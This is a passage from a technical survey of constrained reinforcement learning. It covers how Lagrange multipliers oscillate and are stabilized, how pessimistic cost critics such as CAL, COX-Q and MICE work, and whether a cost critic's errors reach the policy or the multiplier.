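An optimistic gradient, which is twice the current gradient minus the previous one, can stop the circling. It extrapolates the latest change, which bends the path inwards. In the same game with the same step size, the distance shrinks to about 0.6 percent of its original value in 1,000 steps. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that the final policy converges if both the policy and λ use optimistic gradients. Their proof is for occupancy measures, for which the problem is convex, and they acknowledge that they have no such theory for the policy-based version.

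They also proved that making only one player optimistic is not always enough. For methods that change only the multiplier, this result covers a special case, because an optimistic multiplier is a PID multiplier with equal proportional and integral gains and no derivative term. In the xy game, if the proportional gain is larger than the integral gain and the steps are small, the players spiral inwards even when the policy takes ordinary steps. Stooke and colleagues damped their oscillations with a proportional gain a hundred times the integral gain, so the result does not rule out their remedy.

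Moskovitz and colleagues tested ReLOAD with neural networks on tasks they had chosen because ordinary methods oscillate on them, so the results don't show how common oscillation is on other tasks. In one task, a simulated walker had to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Ordinary training looked stable when averaged over several runs, but in single runs the walker switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which earned little reward. With ReLOAD, it learned to walk on its knees. ReLOAD also had a better combined score for reward and violation than the ordinary and PID multipliers on all the chosen tasks.

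Regularization is another way to stop the circling. Ding and colleagues add a bonus for random behavior to the policy's objective and a quadratic term in λ, weighted by a small constant τ. The multiplier's update becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d)),

apart from an upper bound on λ. The multiplier now decays slightly at each step, which acts as friction. The price is a small permanent violation, because λ can only stay constant when J_C − d = τλ. With τ = 0.08 and λ = 2, the policy settles 0.16 above the limit. Ding and colleagues show that tightening the limit by a suitable margin removes this violation from the final policy.

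The proof holds for equal, constant step sizes, but they have to be tiny. Bringing both the reward shortfall and the violation below ε takes a τ of order ε², a step size of order ε⁴ and about ε^(−6) iterations. Up to an unknown constant factor, that is a million iterations for ε = 0.1 and a trillion for ε = 0.01. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) extended the regularized approach to any number of constraints, assuming exact knowledge of each policy's reward and cost.

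Ding and colleagues also analyzed an optimistic method whose error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. This is much faster in theory, but the factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1. The theorem also requires that every state can be a starting state and that all optimal policies visit the states equally often. In a small experiment with the same step size for every method, the ordinary method oscillated and its last policy violated the constraint, while the last policies of the regularized and optimistic methods satisfied it. A PID multiplier also oscillated very little, but got much less reward.

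Separate timescales are therefore sufficient under the classical assumptions but not necessary, but the single-timescale proofs depend on the added regularization or optimism. An ordinary PPO-Lagrangian run with a fast multiplier has neither addition, so it isn't covered by the two-timescale or the single-timescale theory.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, connect the two approaches. Their algorithm uses regularization and takes K policy steps for every multiplier step. The number of policy steps needed for an error of ε grows roughly as

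ε^(−(2 + 3/2^K)).

The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and about 2.2 for K = 4, and approaches 2 as K increases. Halving the error takes about 11 times as many policy steps at K = 1 but only 4.6 times as many at K = 4. Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra policy steps, so this theory gives little reason to wait for the policy to settle completely.

The result assumes that training starts from a policy already close to the best one for the initial λ, and the algorithm uses each policy's exact expected cost. The exponents also depend partly on how tight the proofs are. For one policy step per multiplier step, Lu and colleagues first prove an exponent of 5, then lower it to 3.5 with the better starting policy and a more careful analysis.

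## Pessimistic cost critics: how they work and what they cost

Even a well-timed multiplier gives too small a penalty if the cost critic predicts too little cost. Pessimistic cost critics deliberately raise the prediction. This usually lowers reward, because an agent that overestimates cost avoids behavior that the limit would allow. The main designs raise predicted cost where several critics disagree, for actions the agent has not tried, in the high-cost tail of possible outcomes, or near states where the agent has already incurred cost.

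### A margin that depends on disagreement

CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), the method of Wu and colleagues, trains several cost critics instead of one. They have the same architecture and learn from the same data, but start from different random weights. The policy and the multiplier both use an upper confidence bound,

Q_UCB = mean of the predictions + k × their standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much the critics' predictions differ, which Wu and colleagues treat as a sign of too little data. Suppose five critics predict costs of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and the limit is 25. The mean is 24, so the policy passes if k = 0. The standard deviation is 2.83, so the bound is 25.4 at k = 0.5 and 29.7 at k = 2, and the policy fails at both values.

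Each critic's training target uses only that critic's own prediction for the next state, without the margin. CAL adds the margin once, when it uses the estimate to update the policy or the multiplier, so the margin cannot build up through bootstrapping.

In the example, the policy fails at k = 0.5 even if its true cost is 24. If more data reduced the standard deviation to 1, the bound would drop to 24.5 and the policy would pass. CAL encourages this reduction with an augmented Lagrangian based on the upper bound. With penalty factor σ, the weight on cost is λ + σ(Q_UCB − d), or zero if that is negative. The penalty corrects a risky policy quickly and weakens once the policy is safe, which keeps the policy close to one local optimum. New data then come mostly from that area, so the critics' estimates there move closer together. This shrinks the margin and lets the policy use more of the cost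 allowance.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough σ, the policy and the multiplier slow down steadily near a local optimum. The proof treats the upper bound as a fixed function of the policy, so it does not show that the critics become accurate. In two test tasks, though, the disagreement fell towards zero. The upper bound approached the true cost from above in one task, but in the other, the button-pressing task with sparse costs, the bound did not start out above the true cost.

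The main experiments used Safety Gym and running tasks with a speed limit, with six training runs per method. CAL outperformed three other off-policy methods when data were limited. It also earned about as much reward as the best on-policy methods, which trained on five million steps. None of those on-policy methods stayed within the cost limit on every task.

Removing one part of CAL at a time is more informative about causes. With k = 0, violations rose sharply, and training did not end with a safe policy on two button-pressing tasks. Without the quadratic penalty, reward and cost both oscillated severely. Neither part could replace the other, which suggests that biased predictions and unstable updates both contributed to violations. But a positive k also acts like a stricter cost limit. Training with k = 0 and a lower limit would show whether the margin has to vary with the critics' disagreement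 or any margin would work.

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform, where a policy bids for advertising slots and has to meet each advertiser's target return. The policy could change only once a week. The four-week test produced 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers. In the last week, CAL's violation rate was 17.3 percent, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 percent for four other methods, and CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method. Pessimism reduced violations here without reducing revenue, but violations remained common.

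CAL can produce overly cautious policies when costs are sparse. Wu and colleagues usually updated the networks 20 times per environment step, and in their running tasks the cost was the runner's speed, which gives the critics information at every step. When Li and colleagues tested CAL with costs of 0 or 1, that many updates quickly made the policy over-conservative, so they reduced the number to one.

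### Raising the cost of untried actions

Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed conservative safety critics in 2021. This design needs only one critic and changes how it trains. In simplified form, the critic minimizes

½(prediction error)² + α[Q_C(s, a_data) − Q_C(s, a_π)],

where a_data is the recorded action, a_π is an action that the current policy would take, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Lowering this loss means raising the predicted cost of the policy's action relative to the recorded one. If the policy still behaves as it did when it collected the data, the two terms cancel on average. If it has moved to new actions, their predicted costs rise.

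This directly opposes the minimization bias. It also works when all the critics in a group would agree. But the penalty does not distinguish a dangerous new action from a harmless one. The prediction error is computed only on recorded actions, so no observed outcome limits the predicted cost of an action missing from the data. How far that prediction rises depends on α and on how the network generalizes from similar actions.

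### Using the costly tail

A critic can also predict a range of possible costs and let the policy respond to the expensive end. Qisong Yang and colleagues did this in 2021 with worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an extension of SAC. It replaces the expected cost with the average over the worst share α of outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk. If costs follow a normal distribution, the average of the worst tenth is

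mean + 1.755 × standard deviation.

With a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, this is 27.0, which exceeds a limit of 25.

WCSAC's formula resembles CAL's. However, CAL's standard deviation measures uncertainty about the average cost, which should shrink with more data, while WCSAC's measures real variation between outcomes, which remains even when the critic is perfect. WCSAC therefore both compensates for low predictions and enforces a stricter limit. For example, the earlier policy with five 500-cost episodes in every hundred meets an average limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes average 250. Wu and colleagues found WCSAC's learned variance less stable than the disagreement between CAL's critics, and suggest that this may partly explain why CAL did better.

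COX-Q, Li and colleagues' method, uses critics that each predict a set of quantiles, the levels that cost stays under with given probabilities. It pools the quantiles from five critics, sorts them and drops the lowest before computing the training target. For example, if the pooled cost quantiles are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 18, dropping the two zeros raises their mean from 5 to 6.25. For reward, COX-Q drops the highest quantiles instead.

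Unlike CAL's margin, this increase enters the training target, so it can accumulate, as underestimation does. At γ = 0.99, an extra 0.1 at every backup would eventually raise predictions by 9.9. Li and colleagues found that dropping too many quantiles hindered learning in navigation tasks, where costs are sparse. For those tasks, they kept all the quantiles and used a WCSAC-style estimate that emphasizes the higher-cost half of the distribution.

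Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on four running robots and the five navigation tasks, with ten runs per method. On the running tasks, it learned faster than the other methods, and its final policies had almost no cost, well below the limit, which is given as 5 in the main text and 25 in an appendix. On the navigation tasks, the average cost settled below the limit of 10 in both training and testing, and reward matched or exceeded that of the other off-policy methods.

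### Collecting data without too much caution

If a pessimistic critic wrongly predicts a high cost for a safe action, the policy avoids that action and never collects the data that would correct the prediction. ORAC, which James McCarthy and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore explores using optimistic bounds on reward and cost, so it favors actions that could plausibly bring high reward and low cost. The policy itself still learns from pessimistic cost estimates.

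ORAC does not limit how much cost this exploration incurs, but COX-Q restricts it in two ways. Where predicted cost is already above the limit, COX-Q explores only in directions that should neither raise cost nor lower reward. Elsewhere, it shortens any step that would take the average cost prediction over the limit. If that prediction is 2.1, the limit is 2.5 and each unit of movement adds 0.2, the step can be at most two units long. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the cost estimates are reliable, which they often are not early in training.

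In a comparison of versions with and without these restrictions, the restrictions kept training costs within the limit on the running tasks, while ORAC's exploration raised those costs. On the navigation tasks, COX-Q performed about as well with its own exploration method, with ORAC's or with neither. The reward and cost directions conflicted in fewer than 10 percent of early steps on those tasks, so there were few conflicts for the restrictions to resolve.

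Li and colleagues also trained simulated cars to overtake, cross a junction without traffic lights and turn at a T-junction. They trained each method only once, then tested it for 2,000 episodes per scenario.

| Scenario | Test collisions: CAL | Test collisions: ORAC | Test collisions: COX-Q | Unsafe events in training: CAL | Unsafe events in training: ORAC | Unsafe events in training: COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
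| Overtaking | 186 | 97 | 99 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | 23 | 18 | 12 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 36 | 28 | 21 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

ORAC and COX-Q used the same type of critic here, so comparing them mainly shows the effect of exploration. In the overtaking test, ORAC's car ran out of time in 887 episodes and COX-Q's in none, so optimistic exploration doesn't always prevent overcautious driving. CAL had the fewest accidents in training but more collisions than COX-Q in testing, so the better choice depends on whether training happens in simulation or on real roads. None of the methods came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01. Even at the intersection, COX-Q had 14 collisions and departures from the road, each with a cost of 10, for an average cost of 0.07.

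### Extra cost near remembered danger

MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), the method of Gao and colleagues, keeps a memory of states in which the latest policy incurred a cost. It then charges an artificial "intrinsic" cost in similar states. First it compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers, using a random projection that roughly preserves distances. Then it finds the ten nearest states in memory and computes

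c_I = √(Σ 0.001/(l² + 0.001)),

where l is the distance to each one. If all ten are at a distance of 1, c_I is about 0.1. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and for ten exact matches it is 3.2. MICE then normalizes these values.

The training target for the cost critic becomes

c + βc_I + γQ_C(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The weight β rises when the critic predicts too little cost and falls when it predicts too much. Gao and colleagues update it by

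β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − αε/c_I)),

where n counts the updates, α is the critic's step size, and ε is the prediction minus the true value, which they estimate from sampled episodes.

The factor γⁿ makes the intrinsic cost fade. At γ = 0.99 and with no measured bias, β falls to 64 percent of its starting value after ten updates and to almost zero after fifty. A negative ε raises β again, but γⁿ is only 0.007 by update 500, so the published rule can hardly correct an underestimate that persists until then.

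Gao and colleagues' proof that the critic converges to the correct cost function requires this fading. The proof assumes that the problem is finite, with values that fit in a table, and that every action is tried infinitely often in every state, including the dangerous actions MICE is meant to prevent. It therefore rules out permanent pessimism under ideal conditions, but does not address safety during training.

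A second theorem bounds the cost after one policy update:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d − I + √(2φ)γε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here I is the new policy's expected total of weighted intrinsic cost, φ limits the size of the update, and ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound is lower than the corresponding one for CPO by I. With Gao and colleagues' settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400 times ε_C, so an ε_C of only 0.1 allows a violation of 140. The proof also assumes exact advantages, so it does not account for the critic errors that motivated the method. Because I depends on β, the improvement disappears as the intrinsic cost fades.

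The experiments are stronger evidence for MICE. Gao and colleagues combined it with CPO and with a PID multiplier and tested it on four navigation and four running tasks, with six runs of ten million steps per method and a cost limit of 25. MICE reduced violations compared with the original algorithms and earned similar reward. On the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training. It was about as safe as Saute and Simmer, two methods designed for zero violations, and earned more reward. Its cost predictions also moved close to the measured values.

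In one ablation, Gao and colleagues tested whether any added cost would have the same effect by replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants reduced reward, and 5 produced more violations than 3. Random variation between runs may partly explain that difference, but no constant matched MICE. A constant raises all predictions equally, so it gives the policy no information about which actions lead to danger. The test is therefore good evidence that where the extra cost is added matters, as well as how much is added.

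MICE probably cannot recognize a kind of danger that the agent has never encountered. Its memory follows the latest policy, so it may also run short of examples of danger after a long safe period, unlike the permanent store of danger states that Lipton and colleagues used. Searching the memory adds computation in proportion to its size.

### When caution flattens the cost map

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe But Not Sorry* that conservative safety critics raise predicted costs almost everywhere. Suppose a safe action has a true future cost of 2 and a dangerous one 10. Adding 5 to both keeps the difference at 8, so the policy's gradient is unchanged. But if the critic predicts 9 and 11, the difference is only 2, and the gradient away from the dangerous action is a quarter as large. Bethell and colleagues argue that such small differences in predicted cost stall learning,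 especially when λ is high and nearly every action looks unsafe.

Their alternative, the uncertain safety critic, adjusts the conservative penalty for each recorded step. Its uncertainty score, u, is higher when the predicted cost depends more on network weights that the rest of the batch barely constrains. The critic multiplies the penalty by log(1 + u), then doubles it if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A familiar step with u = 0.1 and a below-average predicted cost gets a multiplier of 0.10, while an unfamiliar step with u = 10 and an above-average predicted cost gets 4.8.

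The conservative term compares the recorded action with actions drawn at random from the whole action space. Bethell and colleagues intend it to raise the predicted costs of the random actions. The published formula has the opposite sign, so minimizing it would lower those costs and raise the predicted cost of the recorded action. The sign may be a misprint, but anyone implementing the method from the formula would get a different critic from the one intended.

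A second stage, called refinement, tries to reduce the uncertainty itself. For the most uncertain steps, it builds a target from the costs of nearby steps that are less uncertain, giving closer ones more weight. A step halfway between two others with costs of 0 and 0.2 gets a target of 0.1. This is reasonable where danger increases gradually, but it could blur the edge of a hazard. A further penalty keeps each correction small.

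The reported reduction of about 40 percent in safety violations comes from a task where a car presses buttons. The average training cost there was 6.01, compared with 9.50 for DDPG, an algorithm with no safety mechanism, which is a 37 percent reduction. The reported 83 percent reduction in gradient error comes from one navigation task, where the error in the slope of the cost map was 0.10 for the new critic and 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic. The conservative critic's error was 1.95, which supports the claim about flat maps, but it was the best of the three at separating safe areas from hazardous ones.

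The results from five training runs per method, with reward in brackets after the average training cost, give a more mixed picture:

| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain safety critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 1.02 (6.60) | 1.03 (6.56) | 0.96 (6.55) |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 5.65 (7.54) | 5.28 (8.65) | 5.05 (8.84) |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 5.96 (5.12) | 5.57 (5.48) | 6.01 (6.38) |
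| CarButton2 | 5 | 4.04 (2.48) | 6.49 (6.45) | 6.32 (7.69) |
| FetchReach | 5 | 3.18 (1.98) | 3.91 (−1.53) | 3.20 (3.92) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.32 (3.19) | 2.71 (4.13) | 0.20 (3.76) |

The uncertain safety critic had a lower cost than the conservative critic on five tasks and a higher reward on four, but its average cost still exceeded the limit on four tasks. The conservative critic had a higher reward than the ordinary critic on four tasks, including CarGoal2, where Bethell and colleagues measured its poor gradients. So a flat cost map does not always stall learning, or at least it did less harm on that task than the ordinary critic's errors.

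Bethell and colleagues' longer 2025 version also reports ten test runs of each trained policy. On CarButton2, the ordinary critic's policy incurred no cost but never reached the button. The conservative critic's policy succeeded in 80 percent of runs and the uncertain safety critic's in all of them. A policy can therefore be over-conservative even when its critic has no built-in pessimism. But on the three tasks where the uncertain safety critic's training cost exceeded the limit of 5, its average test cost was between 13.6 and 20.3. The method also took up to twice as long to train as the others.

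The agent in these experiments also screens its actions. If an action's predicted cost is too high, the agent considers random variations of it and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. This can prevent accidents, but according to the minimization argument, picking the lowest of several noisy estimates is how underestimation begins.

### A correction that fits one multiplier may not fit another

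Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* that the right amount of pessimism can change during training. They trained SAC on a one-legged running robot with a speed limit, holding the multiplier at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. At each setting, they estimated cost using the lower, the higher and the average of two critics' predictions. The estimates were mostly too high with the multiplier at zero and mostly too low at the other three settings.

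Because the multiplier λ was fixed, its lag cannot explain the difference. The critic underestimated cost only when λ was positive, as the minimization argument predicts. That argument does not explain why the critic overestimated cost when λ was zero, so there must also have been another source of error. A margin that corrects the critic while λ is high may be unnecessary, or even harmful, once λ has fallen.

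Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore adjust the correction during training. Their method averages the predictions of several critics after leaving out some of the lowest or highest. For example, if the critics predict 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, leaving out the two lowest gives an average of 26, and leaving out the two highest gives 22. A PID controller chooses how many to omit, based on the difference between predicted costs and those measured in test episodes. They prove that this choice can shift the expected estimate from too low to too high, assuming that all actions have the same true value and that the critics' errors are random and evenly spread. Unlike CAL's margin, the method can correct in both directions, but the extra test episodes would add risk outside a simulator.

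### Critics that agree and are wrong

Disagreement between critics is a useful warning only if they disagree on the actions whose costs they predict wrongly. Suppose five critics predict costs of 19.8, 19.9, 20, 20.1 and 20.2 for an action whose true cost is 40. With k = 2, the upper bound is only 20.3, and k would have to be about 141 for the bound to reach the true cost.

The critics could plausibly agree in this way because they share an architecture and a dataset. If a replay buffer contains no collisions, every critic can fit the data by predicting zero, and adding more critics would not correct the error. This may be why CAL's upper bound did not exceed the true cost early in the button-pressing task. Gao and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the bias that a second critic did not remove.

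The main limitation of COX-Q, according to Li and colleagues, is that its critics all learn from the same pooled quantiles and so may become too similar around unfamiliar actions, where their disagreement matters most. Li and colleagues suggest adding fixed random functions to the critics, or otherwise forcing their predictions to differ where data are scarce. They also suggest replaying rare, informative steps more often, which would address the lack of data directly.

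Other designs depend less on disagreement between critics. A conservative safety critic raises the estimated cost of a new action even if every critic in a group would predict that it is safe. The uncertain safety critic calculates an uncertainty score from a single network, and in Bethell and colleagues' tests, predictions with higher scores had larger errors. However, the score measures how well the data determine a prediction, so it can still be low if the data are misleading, for example because the robot's sensors do not distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one.

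### Optimistic policies and a pessimistic multiplier

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) is a theoretical paper that divides caution between the policy and the multiplier in another way. It considers problems small enough to represent in a table, where the agent has to learn the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. Earlier algorithms of this kind guaranteed that total violation over K episodes grows no faster than about √K, so a hundred times as many episodes could bring ten times as much violation. Liu and colleagues proved that total violation can remain below a fixed amount, while the total shortfall in reward still grows as √K.

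Their algorithm chooses each policy using optimistic estimates. It raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost of state-action pairs it has rarely visited, which encourages exploration. The multiplier's update adds a safety margin ε_k in episode k:

λ ← max(0, λ + Ĵ_C + ε_k − d),

where Ĵ_C is the policy's optimistic cost estimate. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The policy update divides λ by a factor that grows as √k, so a rising λ does not by itself mean an ever stronger penalty.

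Adding up the updates gives a version of the accounting bound for multipliers:

Σ(J_C − d) ≤ λ_final + Σ(J_C − Ĵ_C) − Σε_k.

The first two terms on the right can grow as √K. The margins also add up to about √K, and Liu and colleagues choose them large enough to cancel that growth. The remainder does not depend on the number of episodes, but it does depend on a cost c₀, below the limit d, that the algorithm must know some policy achieves. Halving the gap d − c₀ makes the remainder at least four times as large.

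Like the accounting bound, this result covers only net violation. Liu and colleagues obtain a stronger result when the agent starts with a known safe policy. The agent uses that policy until its estimates are good enough, then picks the most rewarding policy whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. With high probability, every policy it tries has an expected cost within the limit.

CAL uses pessimistic cost estimates for both the policy and the multiplier, while ORAC and COX-Q are optimistic only when they explore. All three could be compared with a simpler method based on Liu and colleagues' first algorithm, which would use an ordinary cost critic and tighten the cost limit by a safety margin that shrinks over time. The margin would have to be far smaller than the one in the proof. For a problem with ten states, two actions and ten-step episodes, and a 5 percent chance that the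 guarantee fails, the proof's margin is still about 13 after 100 million episodes, although no episode can cost more than 10.

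## Does the critic's error reach the multiplier or only the policy?

When a cost critic underestimates cost, a larger multiplier λ can often make up for the weak penalty, but only if λ responds to the cost of real episodes. If λ responds to the critic's prediction, the same error that weakens the penalty also stops λ from rising.

### What sets λ in each method

RCPO trains its policy with a critic of discounted cost but updates λ from sampled values of the original constraint, which Tessler and colleagues consider important for ensuring that the policy satisfies it. PPO-Lagrangian has the same division. OmniSafe's implementation updates the multiplier from the average cost of recent episodes, and the critic affects only the policy's update. The SafePO and FSRL libraries also update λ from recorded costs.

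Off-policy methods vary more. CAL averages its pessimistic cost estimate over a batch from the replay buffer and moves λ according to the difference from the limit. COX-Q also uses a pessimistic estimate for both updates in its navigation tasks. Li and colleagues argue that off-policy methods need a limit on the critic's scale, so they multiply the episode limit by

(1 − γ^T)/(T(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of steps in an episode. With γ = 0.975 and 400 steps, their navigation limit of 10 becomes 1.0.

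An algorithm that trains on stored data can still update λ without using the critic. OmniSafe's Lagrangian versions of SAC, TD3 and DDPG train their critics on stored data but update λ from measured episode costs. "SAC-Lagrangian" can therefore refer to an algorithm that updates λ from the critic's estimates or to one that updates it from measured costs. The two respond differently to the same critic error, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

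| Method | Cost signal for the policy | Cost signal for λ |
|---|---|---|
| RCPO | Critic | Sampled cost |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Critic | Measured episode cost |
| SAC, TD3 and DDPG with a multiplier, in OmniSafe | Critic | Measured episode cost |
| CAL | Critic's upper bound | Critic's upper bound |
| COX-Q, navigation tasks | Critic's upper bound | Critic's upper bound |
| MICE with a PID multiplier | Critic with added intrinsic cost | Policy's cost plus a change predicted with the intrinsic cost |

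### When the critic sets λ

Suppose the limit is 25 on the critic's discounted scale and the critic's bias is −9.9, the level to which an error of 0.1 per backup can grow. λ stops changing when the critic predicts 25, although the true cost is then 34.9. The multiplier's update doesn't correct this, so the violation lasts as long as the bias does. A smaller bias is more realistic for Safety Gym, where the usual limit is about 2.5 on the discounted scale. A bias of −1 would then let training settle at a true cost of 3.5, or about 35 per episode.

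The accounting bound shows the difference between the two designs. Let Ĵ be the cost figure that the multiplier's update uses. Over K rounds, the average excess satisfies

average of (J_C − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK) + average of (J_C − Ĵ).

The first term on the right comes from the rise in λ, and it shrinks as training continues. If λ rises by 5 with a step size of 0.01, the term is 1.5 after 330 rounds and 0.17 after 3,000. The second term is the average underestimate, which does not shrink unless the critic improves. With measured costs, the second term is sampling error, which averages out over many rounds.

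A pessimistic critic produces an offset in the other direction. If the limit on discounted cost is 2.5 and CAL's upper bound stays 0.5 above the true cost, λ settles when the true cost is 2.0, and the policy leaves a fifth of its allowance unused.

Even a perfect critic can move λ in the wrong direction if the update averages its predictions over the wrong states. Suppose the cost limit is 2.5 and half the states in a batch come from an older, more cautious policy. The current policy's future cost is 1.5 from those states and 3 from the states it now visits, which make up the other half. The average is 2.25, so λ falls even though the current policy exceeds the limit.

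Measured costs can be out of date too. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that an update from measured costs is unbiased if the expected measurement equals the current policy's expected cost. Episodes that began under an earlier policy may not meet this condition. In preliminary experiments for the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), updating the multiplier frequently from a large set of samples, many from older policies, caused significant overshoot. Using only fresh samples avoids this but makes the estimate noisier or the updates less frequent. Old measurements mainly add delay, because new episodes replace them once the policy stops changing.

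### Which errors mislead the policy

When λ uses measured costs, the critic's error can reach training only through the policy update, and some errors have no effect there. Suppose the critic's error in state s is e(s), the same for every action. Its contribution to the policy gradient is

Σ_a e(s)∇π(a|s) = e(s)∇Σ_a π(a|s) = e(s)∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. In SAC, the policy follows the slope of the predicted cost as the action changes, and adding the same amount for every action does not alter that slope.

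For example, a shortcut might have a reward of 5 and a future cost of 6, and a detour a reward of 3 and a future cost of 2. At λ = 1, their scores (reward minus λ times cost) are −1 and 1, so the detour is better. If the critic underestimates both costs by 2, the scores become 1 and 3, and the detour still leads by 2. If it underestimates only the shortcut's cost, by 3, the scores are 2 and 1, and the policy moves toward the shortcut.

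In this second case, a multiplier that uses measured costs can still correct the policy. With accurate costs, the policy chooses the detour once λ exceeds 0.5, but with the critic's error λ must exceed 2. At a step size of 0.01 and a steady excess of 10, λ passes 0.5 after about five rounds and 2 after about twenty, so the error prolongs the violation by about fifteen rounds but doesn't make it permanent. If the critic underestimates the shortcut's cost by 5, however, it predicts that the shortcut costs less than the detour. Raising λ then makes the policy favor the shortcut more, and no value of λ can correct it.

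The toy model gives the same result for gradual changes. Let the critic detect only a fraction g of the true difference in cost between actions. The equations become

x' = b − μx − gλ,

λ' = αx.

The excess x still returns to zero if g is positive, but λ must reach b/g and the net excess is b/(gα). In the second case above, the critic estimates a difference of 1 instead of 4, so g is a quarter and the net excess is four times as large. The excess follows exactly the same course as it would with a perfect critic and a multiplier a quarter as fast, so a cost curve alone cannot distinguish a weak critic from a slow multiplier. However, the final value of λ is four times as high with the weak critic in this example, so it can be used to tell them apart.

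This delay can become a lasting violation if λ is capped below b/g. It can also become one if the policy settles at a local minimum of the predicted cost where the true cost exceeds the limit. Tessler and colleagues' theorem excludes a similar case by assumption.

PPO's critic usually predicts one value per state, so the advantage of an action depends on the predictions for the current state and the next one. A bias of −9.9 in every state raises each one-step advantage by only 0.099, equally for all actions, so it does no harm. But if the critic underestimates cost mainly in dangerous states, PPO will underestimate the cost of actions that lead there.

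With a quadratic penalty, even a uniform error has another way to affect the policy, because it changes the weight on cost before λ is updated. Wu and colleagues set CAL's penalty factor σ to 10 on most tasks, so an underestimate of 0.4 immediately lowers that weight by as much as 4.

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an extreme failure that began in the policy update. Its SAC baseline sets λ from measured episode costs but updates the policy using the critic's predictions, so the policy can keep improving its objective by finding actions with ever lower predicted costs. With no lower limit, these predictions fell to about −800, although true values must lie between 0 and 100, and the reward collapsed. Measured costs did not prevent this because the baseline updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero. Even at λ = 0.01, a prediction of −800 adds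 as much to the policy's objective as a reward of 8. Setting a minimum prediction of zero excludes such impossible values, but a critic can still wrongly predict zero for a dangerous action.

### Underestimation in CPO and PID Lagrangian

These distinctions weaken the case that underestimation causes violations in on-policy methods. Gao and colleagues infer that it does because the critics in CPO and PID Lagrangian predicted too little cost while the policies broke the limit. PID Lagrangian normally sets λ from measured costs, so underestimation should mainly prolong its violations, which fits their claim about violations during training. But they average their bias measurements over episodes, which doesn't show whether the error differs between actions or states. A large uniform error would look serious in their plots but leave the policy update unchanged. Rising costs could also cause the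 underestimation, if the critic lags behind the policy.

CPO, which keeps no multiplier between updates, adds the critic's predicted change in cost to the current policy's cost and requires the total to stay within the limit. If the current cost is 2.3 and the limit is 2.5, a step with a predicted increase of 0.2 is allowed. If that step actually adds 0.5, the new policy's cost is 2.8. The next update can detect the violation if it measures the current cost, but another wrong prediction can cause a new one, so critic errors can cause repeated violations for as long as the policy keeps changing.

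MICE corrected more of the bias than a second critic did, and it also reduced violations more. This is the best support for Gao and colleagues' inference, because a fuller correction should reduce violations further if underestimation causes them.

However, MICE also makes the constraint stricter. Its PID version adds the predicted change in cost, including the intrinsic cost, to the policy's current cost before comparing the total with d. If the policy stops changing, the ordinary advantages average to zero but the intrinsic cost remains. λ is then steady only when

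J_C = d − I,

where I is the expected total of the weighted intrinsic cost. If I is 5 and the limit is 25, the method aims for a cost of 20, which should reduce violations even if the original critic was perfect.

Strictness may not fully explain why MICE has fewer violations, since a larger constant added cost did not reliably reduce them in Gao and colleagues' ablation. A better control would run the original PID method with an ordinary critic and lower its limit in each round by the value of I from a matching MICE run. If this reduced violations as much as MICE did, correcting the critic would have added little.

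### Crossing the critic with the true cost

To separate the two paths, researchers could give the policy and λ either the learned critic's estimate or the true cost, in all four combinations. If underestimation matters through both paths, the results should look like this:

| Policy uses | λ uses | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned critic | Learned critic | Delay and a lasting offset |
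| Learned critic | True cost | Delay, but no lasting offset if the gradient points the right way |
| True cost | Learned critic | A lasting offset |
| True cost | True cost | Only what the multiplier and step sizes cause |

The last combination is an essential baseline because accurate costs do not remove every problem with λ. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier jumps from one extreme to the other at the cost limit, even when the cost estimate is exact. Any violations in this baseline would have to come from something other than the critic.

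All four versions should use the same step sizes, no pessimistic margin and no quadratic penalty. The true cost used to update λ should be on the same discounted scale as the critic's estimate and averaged over the same kind of states. Otherwise, replacing one signal with the other would also change the constraint.

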